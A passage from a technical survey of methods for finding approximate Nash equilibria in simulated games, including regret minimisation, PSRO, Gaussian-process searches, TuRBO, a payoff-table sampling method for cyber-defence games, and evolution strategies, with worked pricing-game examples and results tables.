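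| Common price | Gain found by trying 1.5 and 2.5 | True regret of each seller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.5 |

The collusive price of 6 now gets the same perfect score as the equilibrium. A profile can score well because no player can gain by deviating or because the inner search missed a profitable deviation, and the outer search treats both cases the same way. The longer the outer search runs, the more chances it has to find profiles on which the inner search fails.

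Martin and Sandholm show that the inner search can be inexact in games with convex exploitability, where the outer search takes steps of decreasing size. The outer search still reaches an equilibrium if the shortfalls of the inner search, each multiplied by the size of the corresponding step, add up to a finite total. With step sizes of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, this condition holds if the shortfall also shrinks like $1/t$ but fails if it stays at 0.1, so the inner search has to keep improving as the outer search approaches an equilibrium.

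Noise can instead push the regret estimate up. If ten prices have the same true profit and each is measured once with a standard deviation of 1, the highest reading will be about 1.5 too high on average. *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games* (Li and Wellman, 2021) reduced this bias when measuring regret by estimating the value of each deviation from 5,000 runs, keeping the ten best, and estimating those again from 50,000 runs. The outer search has the opposite bias because it keeps the lowest of many noisy regret estimates, which is usually too low. Estimating again from fresh runs corrects for lucky readings, but it does not reveal deviations that the search never tried.

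### Letting every player climb at once

A cheaper approach drops the inner search. Every player moves its policy a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, as if the others were standing still, and all players move together. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s policy and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \eta \, v_i(x), \qquad v_i(x) = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

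When there is no formula for the payoffs, a search can estimate $v_i$ from payoffs at slightly perturbed policies.

In the pricing game, $v_i = 12 - 4x_i + x_j$, which is $12 - 3x$ when both sellers charge $x$. Starting from 2 with $\eta = 0.1$, the price moves to 2.6, then 3.02, then 3.314. Each step removes 30% of the remaining distance to 4, so after 20 steps the error is below 0.002. If the step size $\eta$ were above 0.4, any difference between the two sellers' prices would grow instead of shrinking.

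The same rule fails in matching pennies. Player 1's gradient is $2q - 1$ and player 2's is $1 - 2p$. Suppose player 1 plays heads 60% of the time and player 2 plays heads and tails equally often. Player 2 moves towards tails, player 1 then does the same, and their strategies begin to circle the equilibrium, where both play heads half the time. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + 4\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows from 0.1 to about 0.27 in 50 steps. With a smaller step size, the distance grows more slowly but still grows.

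*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) shows that in two-player games with two actions per player, the players' average payoffs under gradient ascent with very small steps converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even when the strategies keep moving. This is little help in finding a policy to store, since the policies at any given moment may still be far from equilibrium.

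Simultaneous ascent does converge in some broad classes of games. One is the class of strictly monotone games, in which

$$\sum_{i} \big(v_i(x) - v_i(y)\big)\,(x_i - y_i) < 0 \quad \text{for all profiles } x \ne y.$$

Strict monotonicity roughly means that each player's pull towards its own best response is stronger than the disturbance from the other players. In the pricing game, if the two profiles differ by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the sum is $-4d_1^2 + 2d_1d_2 - 4d_2^2$, which is negative unless both differences are zero. In matching pennies the sum is always zero, so nothing pulls the players towards the equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) uses strict monotonicity to prove that gradient ascent finds the only equilibrium of a game with smoothed payoffs. That equilibrium is also an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the original game.

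Simultaneous ascent is also well suited to potential games, in which a single function changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. In these games, simultaneous ascent is ordinary hill climbing on that function. The pricing game has such a function, $12x_1 + 12x_2 - 2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2 + x_1x_2$, which peaks at (4, 4). In general, the climb may end at a local peak that is lower than the highest one.

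Play can converge to an equilibrium even when the gradients are noisy. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, studied players whose gradient estimates have errors that average to zero. They proved that play converges with probability 1 when the equilibrium is globally stable, meaning that the players' gradients taken together point towards it from any other profile. If this holds only near the equilibrium, play that starts close enough converges with high probability.

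For games that cycle, a common remedy is optimistic ascent, which adds a correction based on how the gradient has just changed:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \eta\, v(x^t) + \gamma\,\big(v(x^t) - v(x^{t-1})\big).$$

The correction accounts for where the other players are heading. In matching pennies with $\eta = \gamma = 0.1$, the distance from the equal mix now falls from 0.1 to about 0.036 in 50 steps. A related method, extragradient, takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses it to move from the original point. This needs two new gradient estimates per step, while optimistic ascent needs only one because it reuses the previous estimate.

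These corrections do not always work. In a three-player version of matching pennies, two players each try to match the next player and the third tries not to match the first. Martin and Sandholm found that plain, optimistic and extragradient ascent all diverged in this game, while their own methods converged. Their methods return to minimising regret, but they train the deviations alongside the profile instead of running a new inner search for each profile. In one version, a neural network takes the current profile as input and outputs a deviation for each player, so the deviations adjust as soon as the profile changes.

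Many economic games are easier. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2022) found that simultaneous ascent was enough to reach approximate equilibria in auctions and in games where players divide resources between battlefields. The corrections brought no further improvement. But small steps can also stop where every player is at a local peak of its own payoff and a large change would still raise a player's payoff. Simultaneous ascent does not measure regret, so only a separate search for deviations can detect this.

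### Growing a pool of policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the old policies instead of replacing them. The method works as follows:

1. Give each player a starting policy, such as one that acts at random.
2. Simulate every combination of the policies in the players' pools and record the average payoffs in a table.
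3. Solve the small game in the table. The result is a mix for each player, with a probability for each policy in its pool.
4. For each player, search for a best response to the others' mixes. In every run, draw each opponent's policy from its mix.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2. Stop when the new policies gain less than a chosen threshold.

In matching pennies, suppose both pools start with heads. Player 2's best response is tails, so it adds tails to its pool. In the new table, player 2 plays tails, so player 1 adds tails too. Both pools now contain both actions, and the table's solution is to play each with equal probability. This is the equilibrium, since no new policy can improve either player's payoff. The procedure reached it by adding two deterministic policies, whereas repeated best responses would have cycled forever.

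The opponents' mixes stay fixed during step 4, so any black-box optimiser can do the search. Step 3 can also choose the mixes without computing an equilibrium. If each mix puts all its weight on the newest policy, PSRO becomes repeated best response. If each mix weights all past policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s.

Bighashdel and colleagues report that in finite games, PSRO with equilibrium mixes eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game, provided step 4 always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists. This may take a long time. In rock-paper-scissors the pool has to include every action, and in some sequential games the number of rounds is exponential. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that the theory centres on two-player zero-sum games. In other games, the table may have several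 equilibria with different payoffs, and the new policies may be good responses only to the one the solver happened to pick. A common precaution is to give every policy in the pool some minimum probability.

A weak best-response search hurts PSRO too, because it can end the procedure too early. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning, the usual tool for step 4, needs a lot of data and may still return a poor response. The damage is more limited than in the nested search, however, because PSRO does not choose its mixes by estimated regret and so does not favour profiles on which the best-response search fails.

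Filling the table also takes a lot of computation. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, it has $K^n$ entries. If five players have 10 policies each, adding an eleventh for everyone means simulating another 61,051 combinations, or 1,001 if the players are interchangeable. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the most compute-intensive part of the method.

Li and Wellman compared growing a pool with minimising regret directly, using the same kind of black-box search over network weights for both. Their games were two auctions with five bidders each. In the scheduling auction, a bidder needs a certain number of time slots and gets no value from fewer. In the identical-goods auction, each extra item is worth less than the one before. They measured regret against all the strategies that any method had produced:

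| Method | Regret, scheduling | Regret, identical goods |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | 19.1 | 49.7 |
| Nested regret minimisation | 3.51 | 7.62 |
| Pool, all policies weighted equally | 3.47 | 28.9 |
| Pool, equilibrium mix | 2.51 | 26.0 |

Repeated best response cycled and hardly improved on its starting point, unlike in Vorobeychik and Wellman's simpler auctions. The equilibrium mix did best in the scheduling auction, and the nested search did best by a wide margin in the auction of identical goods. Li and Wellman suggest that the all-or-nothing values make the scheduling auction sensitive to small changes in the other bids, so a good deterministic strategy is hard to find or may not exist. For identical goods, a single smooth bidding rule works well. This explanation is plausible, but two games are too few to test it.

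PSRO outputs a mix of policies. In a Markov game, a player who follows this mix draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. A network that receives only the current state cannot, in general, reproduce this behaviour unless the draw is added to its inputs.

### Choices to make before the search

The search can vary the action probabilities themselves or the weights of a network that produces them. With 100 states and 10 actions, a table of probabilities has 1,000 entries per player, and it grows with the number of states, but a network need not. Li and Wellman's networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, have about 1,400 weights for a bidder with five values and five bids. That is far more than the two numbers in Vorobeychik and Wellman's linear rules, but the networks can represent many more strategies.

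Restricting the form of the policies also limits what the result means. In a two-item auction, Vorobeychik and Wellman could measure regret only against other strategies of the same restricted form. Where possible, the inner search should cover a wider set of policies than the outer search, because a real competitor isn't bound by the restriction.

A random change to a list of probabilities usually produces numbers that do not add up to 1. The search can instead vary non-negative weights $w_a$ and divide each by their total, so weights of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. This method can represent a probability of exactly zero, but it fails if all the weights are zero. Also, changing a weight by 0.1 affects the probabilities much less when the weights are 30 and 10 than when they are 3 and 1.

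The alternative is softmax, which accepts any real numbers $z_a$:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so it can only approach a deterministic policy. It also becomes insensitive near probabilities of 0 and 1. With two actions, a small change in one $z_a$ moves the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. If a search drifts towards a nearly deterministic policy, small steps back may therefore produce almost no change in payoff. For a continuous action such as a price, softmax can be replaced by a function that maps any number into the permitted range.

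**Simulator runs needed.** With five players and an inner search that tries 50 deviations for each, the nested method evaluates 251 profiles to score one candidate. A step of simultaneous ascent can use as few as 10, two for each player, but such gradient estimates are noisy and the ascent may need many steps. PSRO needs simulator runs both to search for best responses and to fill in the growing payoff table.

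Noise matters most near an equilibrium, so it makes sense to start with rough estimates from a few runs, use more runs as the regrets shrink, and reserve some for an independent test of the final policies.

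## Searching with a statistical model of the payoffs

Vorobeychik and Wellman's nested search starts from scratch at every new profile. But neighbouring profiles usually have similar payoffs, so a surrogate model fitted to every payoff measured so far can help estimate the payoffs of a new profile. This approach suits problems in which each simulator run takes a lot of computation and the search varies only a few numbers.

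### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For any point it gives a predicted payoff and a standard deviation for that prediction. Its main ingredient is a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets how closely the payoffs at two points are related. A common choice is

$$k(x, x') = v \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

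where $v$ is the variance of the payoffs before any measurement and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far one measurement's influence reaches. Software normally picks the values of $v$ and $\ell$ that make the observed data most likely.

Suppose the simulator has returned payoffs $y = (y_1, \dots, y_t)$ with noise variance $\sigma_0^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, and $k(x)$ the vector of kernel values between a new point $x$ and each of them. With payoffs measured relative to their average, the prediction and its variance are

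$$\mu(x) = k(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma_0^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma_0^2 I)^{-1} k(x).$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured payoffs. The variance is small near measured points and returns to $v$ far from them.

A seller in the pricing game has a rival who charges 4. Before any runs, the model predicts a profit of 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and its length scale is 1. A noiseless run at a price of 3 then returns a profit of 30. At a price of 3.1, the model now predicts 29.95 with a standard deviation of 1.0. At 4, it predicts 26.1 with a standard deviation of 8.0 (the true profit is 32). At 6, the measurement has almost no influence, and the model predicts 20.1 with a standard deviation of 10.

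Bayesian optimisation uses both numbers to choose where to run the simulator next. It starts by running the simulator at a few points spread over the space and fitting the model to the results. It then picks the point with the highest value of an acquisition function, runs the simulator there, refits the model, and repeats. Evaluating the acquisition function needs no simulator runs, so an ordinary optimiser can try thousands of candidates. One standard acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a point would beat the best payoff so far. Another is the upper confidence bound, $\mu(x) + b\,\sigma(x)$. With $b = 2$, the three prices above score 31.9, 42.0 and 40.1, so 4 ranks above 3.1 despite its lower predicted profit. A larger $b$ puts more weight on exploring uncertain regions.

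### Regret has to come from the model

A run at a profile returns each player's payoff but not their regret, which also depends on payoffs at other profiles. The methods below therefore fit one Gaussian process per player, which predicts that player's payoff from the whole profile, and compute regret from these models. A run at prices (3.5, 2) then helps to estimate seller 1's regret at every profile where seller 2 charges about 2.

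Al-Dujaili and colleagues built an early method of this kind. They don't search the model for the best deviation. Instead they take the mean $\bar\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma_i$ of the modelled payoff across all of player $i$'s actions, with the other players fixed, and estimate regret as

$$\hat\rho_i(x) = \bar\mu_i + c\,\bar\sigma_i - \mu_i(x), \qquad c \approx 2.33.$$

The justification is that the maximum of a bounded set of values lies some number of standard deviations above their mean. For a uniform distribution, that number is $\sqrt{3}$. For some kernels, both $\bar\mu_i$ and $\bar\sigma_i$ have exact formulas, so no inner search is needed.

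This shortcut is crude, and more data doesn't fix its errors. In the pricing game, where prices range from 0 to 6, a seller facing a rival who charges 2 earns an average profit of 18 across its possible prices, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Even if the model has learned the game perfectly, the formula estimates the best available profit as 32.9, when it is actually 24.5. If all sellers charge the same price, the estimated regret is lowest near a price of 3.1 instead of 4. The published implementation also divides the estimate by $\bar\sigma_i$ to make the search equally sensitive everywhere. In this game, the division happens to move the minimum to about 3.9.

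At each step, the method measures the profile with the smallest maximum estimated regret, except that 5% of the time it measures the profile where the model is most uncertain. Choosing the final answer is harder than in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where one can keep the point with the best measured value, because the regrets here are never measured. The published results plot the lowest true regret among the profiles tried, calculated from the known formulas. A user with only a simulator could not identify the profile that achieved it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention this problem but do not solve it.

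Picheny, Binois and Habbal (2016), in *A Bayesian optimization approach to find Nash equilibria*, had earlier replaced each player's range of actions with a finite list, which makes the best deviation easy to find. Their first acquisition function is the probability that a profile is an equilibrium among the listed actions:

$$P_E(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big[\,u_i(x) \ge u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) \text{ for every listed } x_i'\,\big].$$

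The second method, stepwise uncertainty reduction, draws 20 complete payoff tables at random from the fitted models and finds the equilibrium of each. A wider spread in the payoffs at those equilibria means more uncertainty about the true equilibrium. The method then picks the run that should reduce the spread most, which may be far from the suspected equilibrium.

Picheny and colleagues compared both rules with a fixed-point method, in which players repeatedly move part of the way towards their best responses. The table gives the number of simulator evaluations over five runs.

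| Game | Highest $P_E$ | Uncertainty reduction | Fixed-point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 variables | 9–10 | 8–14 | 200–1,000 |
| 4 players, 8 variables | 83–95 | 81–88 | 3,000–5,000 |
| 4 players, 16 variables | 196–221 | 208–232 | 5,000–7,000 |

In the first game, two of the five fixed-point runs also stopped at a point that was not an equilibrium. In the other two games, four players each try to steer a moving point towards their own corner of a square. Most of the evaluations in these games were the 80 or 160 starting points, and the model-based searches then used at most a few dozen more. But the comparison favours the searches over listed actions, because each player had 17 candidate strategies to cover two or four variables, while the fixed-point method searched the continuous space.

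The lists also grow quickly. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) notes that the number of listed profiles has to stay in the thousands, because computing time grows with the cube of that number. Nine values for each of four variables make 6,561 profiles. Picheny and colleagues handled 83,521 profiles by keeping 1,296 promising ones at each step.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared the grid and continuous methods mainly on a zero-sum game in which player 1 earns $(x_2 - x_2^*)^2 - (x_1 - x_1^*)^2$, with 40 evaluations and 25 repeated runs. Without noise, the grid method had the lowest regret when the grid suited the equilibrium, and the continuous method had the lowest after they shifted the equilibrium. With noise of about a tenth of the payoff range, the continuous method did better in both cases. They recommend the grid for budgets of 25 evaluations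 or fewer. A finer grid of 93 by 93 points ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte machine.

Both methods search for deterministic profiles. If the variables were actions, the methods would find no equilibrium in matching pennies, because $P_E$ would be zero everywhere. The variables can instead be action probabilities, but then there are more of them.

### Confidence bounds on regret

A Gaussian process gives an interval for every payoff, from $l_i(x) = \mu_i(x) - b\,\sigma_i(x)$ to $h_i(x) = \mu_i(x) + b\,\sigma_i(x)$. These turn into an interval for regret:

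$$\max_{x_i'} l_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - h_i(x) \;\le\; \rho_i(x) \;\le\; \max_{x_i'} h_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - l_i(x).$$

Suppose the model estimates that a seller's profit at (2, 2) is between 19 and 21. Across the seller's other prices, the highest lower bound is 22 and the highest upper bound is 27. The seller's regret is then between 1 (22 − 21) and 8 (27 − 19), a range that contains the true value of 4.5.

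Tay and colleagues used such intervals in a 2023 method called UCB-PNE. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (Zhang, Simeone and Poor, 2025) describes and extends it. UCB-PNE first picks the profile that could be closest to equilibrium, meaning the one whose largest lower bound on any player's regret is smallest. It then finds the player with the highest upper bound on regret at that profile and switches this player to its most promising deviation, the one most likely to show that the first profile is not an equilibrium. The simulator runs whichever of the two profiles the model's predictions are less certain for.

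The guarantee is "no-regret" in the sense used in online learning. Averaged over the profiles measured, the largest regret falls towards the smallest that any deterministic profile can achieve. The proof assumes that the payoff functions are as smooth as the chosen kernel implies, with a known limit on their complexity. It also assumes that the search can find the best profile according to the model. Finding that profile is itself an equilibrium problem and can be hard with many variables.

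Han, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *No-Regret Learning of Nash Equilibrium for Black-Box Games via Gaussian Processes*, bound the sum of regrets instead. Their method, ARISE, keeps a region of interest, which contains every profile whose lower bound is zero or less and which could therefore still be an equilibrium. It runs the simulator where the interval is widest within that region, and the region shrinks as the intervals tighten. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of regrets is at most $\epsilon$ after

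$$T \ge \frac{8(n+1)^2}{\log(1+\sigma_0^{-2})} \cdot \frac{\beta\,\hat\gamma_T}{\epsilon^2}$$

evaluations. Here $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate profiles, and $\hat\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ observations could reveal about the payoffs.

The formula shows how the number of evaluations grows, but the bound is too loose to use for setting a budget. With two players, 961 candidate profiles, a noise variance of 0.01, $v = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it would exceed 300,000 evaluations even if $\hat\gamma_T$ were no larger than its value after a single observation. Measuring each of the 961 profiles 300 times would take fewer evaluations and would be enough to tell which of them are approximate equilibria.

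The proof also assumes that the best deviations from the profiles still in the region of interest lie inside that region, because ARISE measures only there. Han and colleagues call this assumption mild because it holds once the region is close to an equilibrium, but it may fail earlier in a search.

They tested ARISE on four games: the same zero-sum game, rock-paper-scissors with the action probabilities as variables, a game in which two firms choose locations in a square, and one in which two advertisers divide budgets among four channels. ARISE matched or beat the earlier methods in all four. Stepwise uncertainty reduction and a version of ARISE without the region of interest both stalled at high regret in three of the games, because they kept exploring profiles that were clearly not equilibria.

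### Cheap approximate runs

Many simulators have a fast, less accurate mode. Zhang and colleagues model the accurate and approximate payoffs together, with a correlation between neighbouring accuracy levels, so fast runs also narrow the intervals for the accurate payoffs. In their first example, a full-accuracy run uses 8 units of the budget per player and a fast run uses 1. With two players, a budget of 32 units allows two full-accuracy runs or 16 fast ones.

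In each episode, the method first makes a series of runs, choosing each for the most information per unit of cost. When this ratio drops below a threshold, or when most of the runs it would choose are accurate ones, it makes one full-accuracy run by the UCB-PNE rule and starts the next episode.

With ten players and four accuracy levels, the multi-fidelity version had lower regret than either UCB-PNE or Picheny and colleagues' $P_E$ rule at every budget, provided that the model used the kernel settings that had generated the payoffs and the stopping threshold was tuned. With the wrong kernel settings, regret rose sharply for all three methods. At budgets up to 400, plain UCB-PNE could then beat the multi-fidelity version, whose model links several accuracy levels and so relies on more assumptions that could be wrong.

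The method also had the lowest regret in a test with five devices sharing a radio channel. For a network of 20 interfering transmitters, Zhang and colleagues report only the total transmission rate, which was higher than with the other methods at moderate interference. A higher total rate doesn't show that the result is closer to equilibrium, just as the sellers' high profits at (6, 6) don't show that (6, 6) is close to equilibrium.

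### TuRBO

All these methods fit one model to the whole space, which no longer works well with more than about 20 variables. In a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, 88% of the volume lies within 0.05 of a face. A few hundred measurements leave nearly all of the cube unexplored, so the model is uncertain almost everywhere and the acquisition function keeps placing runs near the faces. A single length scale may also fit badly if payoffs change quickly in one region and slowly in another.

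TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimisation), which David Eriksson and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives up the global model. It maximises an ordinary function as follows, with every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. Measure a set of starting points and place a box, the trust region, around the best one. Its sides have a base length of 0.8.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements made for this box. Stretch the box along variables that have little effect over short distances and narrow it along the others, keeping its volume the same.
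3. Scatter candidate points inside the box. Draw one random function from the fitted model and run the simulator at the candidate where that function is highest. This rule is called Thompson sampling.
4. If the result beats the best so far, count a success and move the centre of the box there. Otherwise count a failure.
5. After three successes in a row, double the sides, up to a base length of 1.6. After a run of failures about as long as the number of variables, halve them.
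6. When the base length falls below 1/128, discard the box and start another from fresh points.

With 20 variables and one run at a time, TuRBO discards a box after seven halvings, or 140 failures, if no run in it yields an improvement. If several simulators are available, step 3 can draw a separate function for each, which spreads the runs out because the functions differ. TuRBO can also keep several boxes at once and compare the drawn functions across them, so the more promising boxes receive more runs.

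The local model handles more dimensions because it only has to be accurate inside a small box, where a smooth function is simple and the measurements are close together. Eriksson and colleagues tested it on problems with up to 200 variables, using thousands of evaluations. But the search in a box may settle on a local optimum, and then only the restarts or the other boxes can find a better one.

TuRBO suits the search for a best response, because the simulator directly measures a player's payoff against fixed opponents. Using it to minimise regret is riskier, because a weak inner search can underestimate a profile's regret. Every later candidate may then count as a failure, and the trust region shrinks around that profile. Liu's pricing system uses a modified TuRBO to search for equilibria.

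### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

Surrogates can also help with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where filling in the table of payoffs between the policies in the players' pools takes the most computation. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) simulate a few entries of the table and predict the rest. Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), is for two players, whom they call a defender and an attacker.

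Each policy gets a short numerical description, such as the average and spread of its actions in 32 test states. Three small neural networks learn to predict the payoff from a pair of descriptions. Each network trains on a different random resample of all the entries simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds of PSRO. The average of their outputs fills the empty entries, and their disagreement $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ measures uncertainty.

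The method then estimates which policies the equilibrium uses. It solves 32 random versions of the table, each with 80% of the policies and with the unsimulated payoffs drawn at random around their predictions. Averaging the solutions gives a probability for each policy, and the method mixes in a uniform distribution with weight 0.25 so that none gets zero. If $\tilde p_i$ and $\tilde q_j$ are the resulting probabilities of defender policy $i$ and attacker policy $j$, the entry's score is

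$$\alpha(i,j) = \tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j\,\hat\sigma_{ij}.$$

RWPS simulates the entry with the highest score 85% of the time and a random one otherwise. It averages the solutions before multiplying so that the score also covers entries that could decide between them. For example, if one version of the table pairs $d_1$ with $a_1$ and another pairs $d_2$ with $a_2$, those entries are $d_1$ against $a_2$ and $d_2$ against $a_1$.

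### Which payoff errors matter

A partly predicted table will contain some large errors, and under an older result of Tuyls and colleagues, even one of them weakens the guarantee on an equilibrium computed from the table. If $\tau$ is the largest error anywhere in the table, then at an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, the table understates the payoff of a player's best deviation by at most $\tau$ and overstates the player's current payoff by at most $\tau$. True regret is therefore at most $2\tau$.

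Lanier and colleagues sharpen this by noticing that a player meets only the policies its opponent uses. If $D$ and $\hat D$ are the defender's true and estimated payoffs and the attacker plays $\hat q$, then

$$\rho_D \;\le\; 2\max_i \sum_j \hat q_j\,\big|\hat D_{ij} - D_{ij}\big| \;\le\; 2\tau,$$

and the same holds for the attacker with the roles exchanged. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the attacker plays its first policy 90% of the time, its second 10% and its third never. In the defender's worst row, the errors against these three are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.6. The old bound is 1.2, which is no information at all. The new one is $2(0.009 + 0.005) = 0.028$.

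An even tighter bound uses the direction of each error, since only underestimating a deviation's payoff or overestimating the equilibrium payoff can make the estimated regret too low. In 240 test runs, this bound exceeded the true regret by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the old bound.

The weighted bound also shows which entries to simulate if the predictions are to have no effect on it. They are all the entries that pair any policy of one player with a policy the other player uses. If the pools have $n_D$ and $n_A$ policies and the equilibrium uses $s_D$ and $s_A$ of them, the number of entries is

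$$B^* = n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

In a 21-by-21 payoff table, checking an equilibrium that uses two policies per player requires 80 of the 441 entries. If the equilibrium uses 12 policies per player, checking it requires 360 entries, so predicting the rest saves little.

### Results on synthetic games and cyber-defence simulators

Lanier and colleagues ran PSRO for twelve rounds, during which the pools grew from 3 to 14 policies per player. In each round, the budgeted methods could simulate 5% of the payoff table, which was about ten entries in the last round. They tested two games. In the first, each policy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs, and its description reveals that quality. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three battlefields. The results table gives the final exploitability, averaged over 16 runs. In this paper,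 exploitability means the largest regret as a fraction of the payoff range.

| How the payoff table was filled | Hidden quality | Blotto |
|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Same prediction model, random entries | 0.058 | 0.162 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random entries, one flat value for the rest | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry simulated | 0.036 | 0.045 |

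The budgeted methods used 256 simulator runs, and the complete table used 784. In the hidden-quality game, the difference between RWPS and the complete table could be due to chance, but in Blotto the complete table was clearly better.

The second and fifth rows separate the effects of the two parts of the method. In both games, adding the prediction model to random sampling accounts for 62% of the total improvement, and choosing the entries by score accounts for the other 38%. This split counts the model first because the score cannot work without the model's uncertainty, so the 38% includes any benefit from combining the two.

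The size of the gain depends on how informative the descriptions are. In a smaller test with five runs, Lanier and colleagues replaced the informative descriptions in the hidden-quality game with random numbers. RWPS went from 0.045 to 0.060, while minimum-regret-first search, which ignores descriptions, stayed at 0.053. Even with useless descriptions, the model still learned which policies tend to do well or badly overall, which accounted for most of its advantage over random sampling.

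The experiments also used two cyber-defence simulators. In CyGym an attacker takes over computers in a network, and in the new Agentic Network Security Game the attacker plants instructions that subvert AI agents. The payoff tables were missing 11 of 36 entries in CyGym and 13 of 49 in the agent game. In both, RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one missing entry. Random choice with the same predictions did almost as well in CyGym. In the agent game random choice needed four entries, so the advantage there came from choosing entries by score. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that could simulate any entries ended up about equal, because the noise was larger than the differences between payoffs.

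These tests show how efficiently RWPS fills in a table, but they measure regret only against the six or seven policies in each pool, so they don't measure how well the defence would perform against a new attack.

The paper's conclusion also overstates the result by claiming that an analyst can state how exploitable a defence is without simulating the full game. The sharper bounds depend on the true payoffs, which the analyst doesn't have. Lanier and colleagues do give a bound that needs only simulated payoffs, by assuming that every unsimulated deviation earns the maximum possible payoff. In their tests, this bound was about 0.94 in the hidden-quality games and 0.52 in Blotto, while the true exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. Most of the gap comes from having only four runs per entry. Certifying an exploitability of 0.10 in the hidden-quality game would take 101 runs for each of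 the 80 necessary entries, or 8,080 in total, whereas simulating every entry in the table four times takes 1,764.

### Where surrogates fail

Gaussian-process methods for games are limited mainly by the number of dimensions they can handle. In the tests above, they searched over between 2 and about 20 variables. Li and Wellman's bidding networks have about 1,400 weights each, far too many for a Gaussian process to model payoffs as a function of the weights. RWPS avoids this problem by modelling payoffs for pairs of policies that another method has already trained.

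A Gaussian process reduces the effect of noise by averaging over neighbouring measurements, so it needs fewer runs at each point than a direct comparison of two profiles would. Noise still matters, though, because regret is a difference between two predictions. To detect the possible gain at prices of (3.9, 3.9), both predictions have to be accurate to about 0.03% of the range of profits.

The intervals around the predictions are reliable only if the kernel suits the payoffs. In a sealed-bid auction, raising a bid just above a rival's can turn a loss into a win, so the payoff jumps. A smooth kernel blurs the jump, and the model may give narrow intervals around wrong predictions on both sides of it. Neural networks can also be unreliable with little data. In the agent security game, networks trained on 36 known entries predicted the 13 missing ones worse than a flat average, so Lanier and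 colleagues used a simpler model with one effect per row and one per column.

They also prove that changing the scoring rule cannot remove the danger. Two attacker policies may behave identically in the test states, and so have the same description, even though one is harmless and the other very damaging. A deterministic rule that uses only descriptions and past results can then miss the damaging one at any budget short of the full table. Random draws will eventually find it. Simulating every attacker policy against the defender's equilibrium policies finds it sooner, if it does well against them.

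## Searching over network weights by random perturbation

A Gaussian process cannot model payoffs as a function of 1,400 network weights, but evolution strategies can still search over them. These methods repeatedly add small random numbers to all the weights at once, measure how the payoff changes, and shift the weights towards the perturbations that raised it. They need no model of the payoffs and hardly any computation between simulator runs. However, they need many runs, often millions, so they suit policies that are already neural networks and games that a computer can simulate very quickly.

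### The gradient of a smoothed payoff

Let $f(x)$ be the payoff of a policy with $d$ weights $x$, and let $z$ be a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Averaging the payoff over perturbations of size $\sigma$ gives a smoothed payoff:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \sigma z)\big] = \int f(y)\, \varphi_\sigma(y - x)\, dy,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of $\sigma z$. In the integral, $x$ appears only inside the density, so we can differentiate with respect to $x$ without differentiating $f$. The derivative of the normal density is the density itself times $(y-x)/\sigma^2$. Substituting $y - x = \sigma z$ gives

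$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \sigma z)\, z\big].$$

This is the pseudo-gradient. The formula holds even if $f$ has jumps, and a simulator can supply everything on its right-hand side. There are three common ways to estimate it from random draws of $z$:

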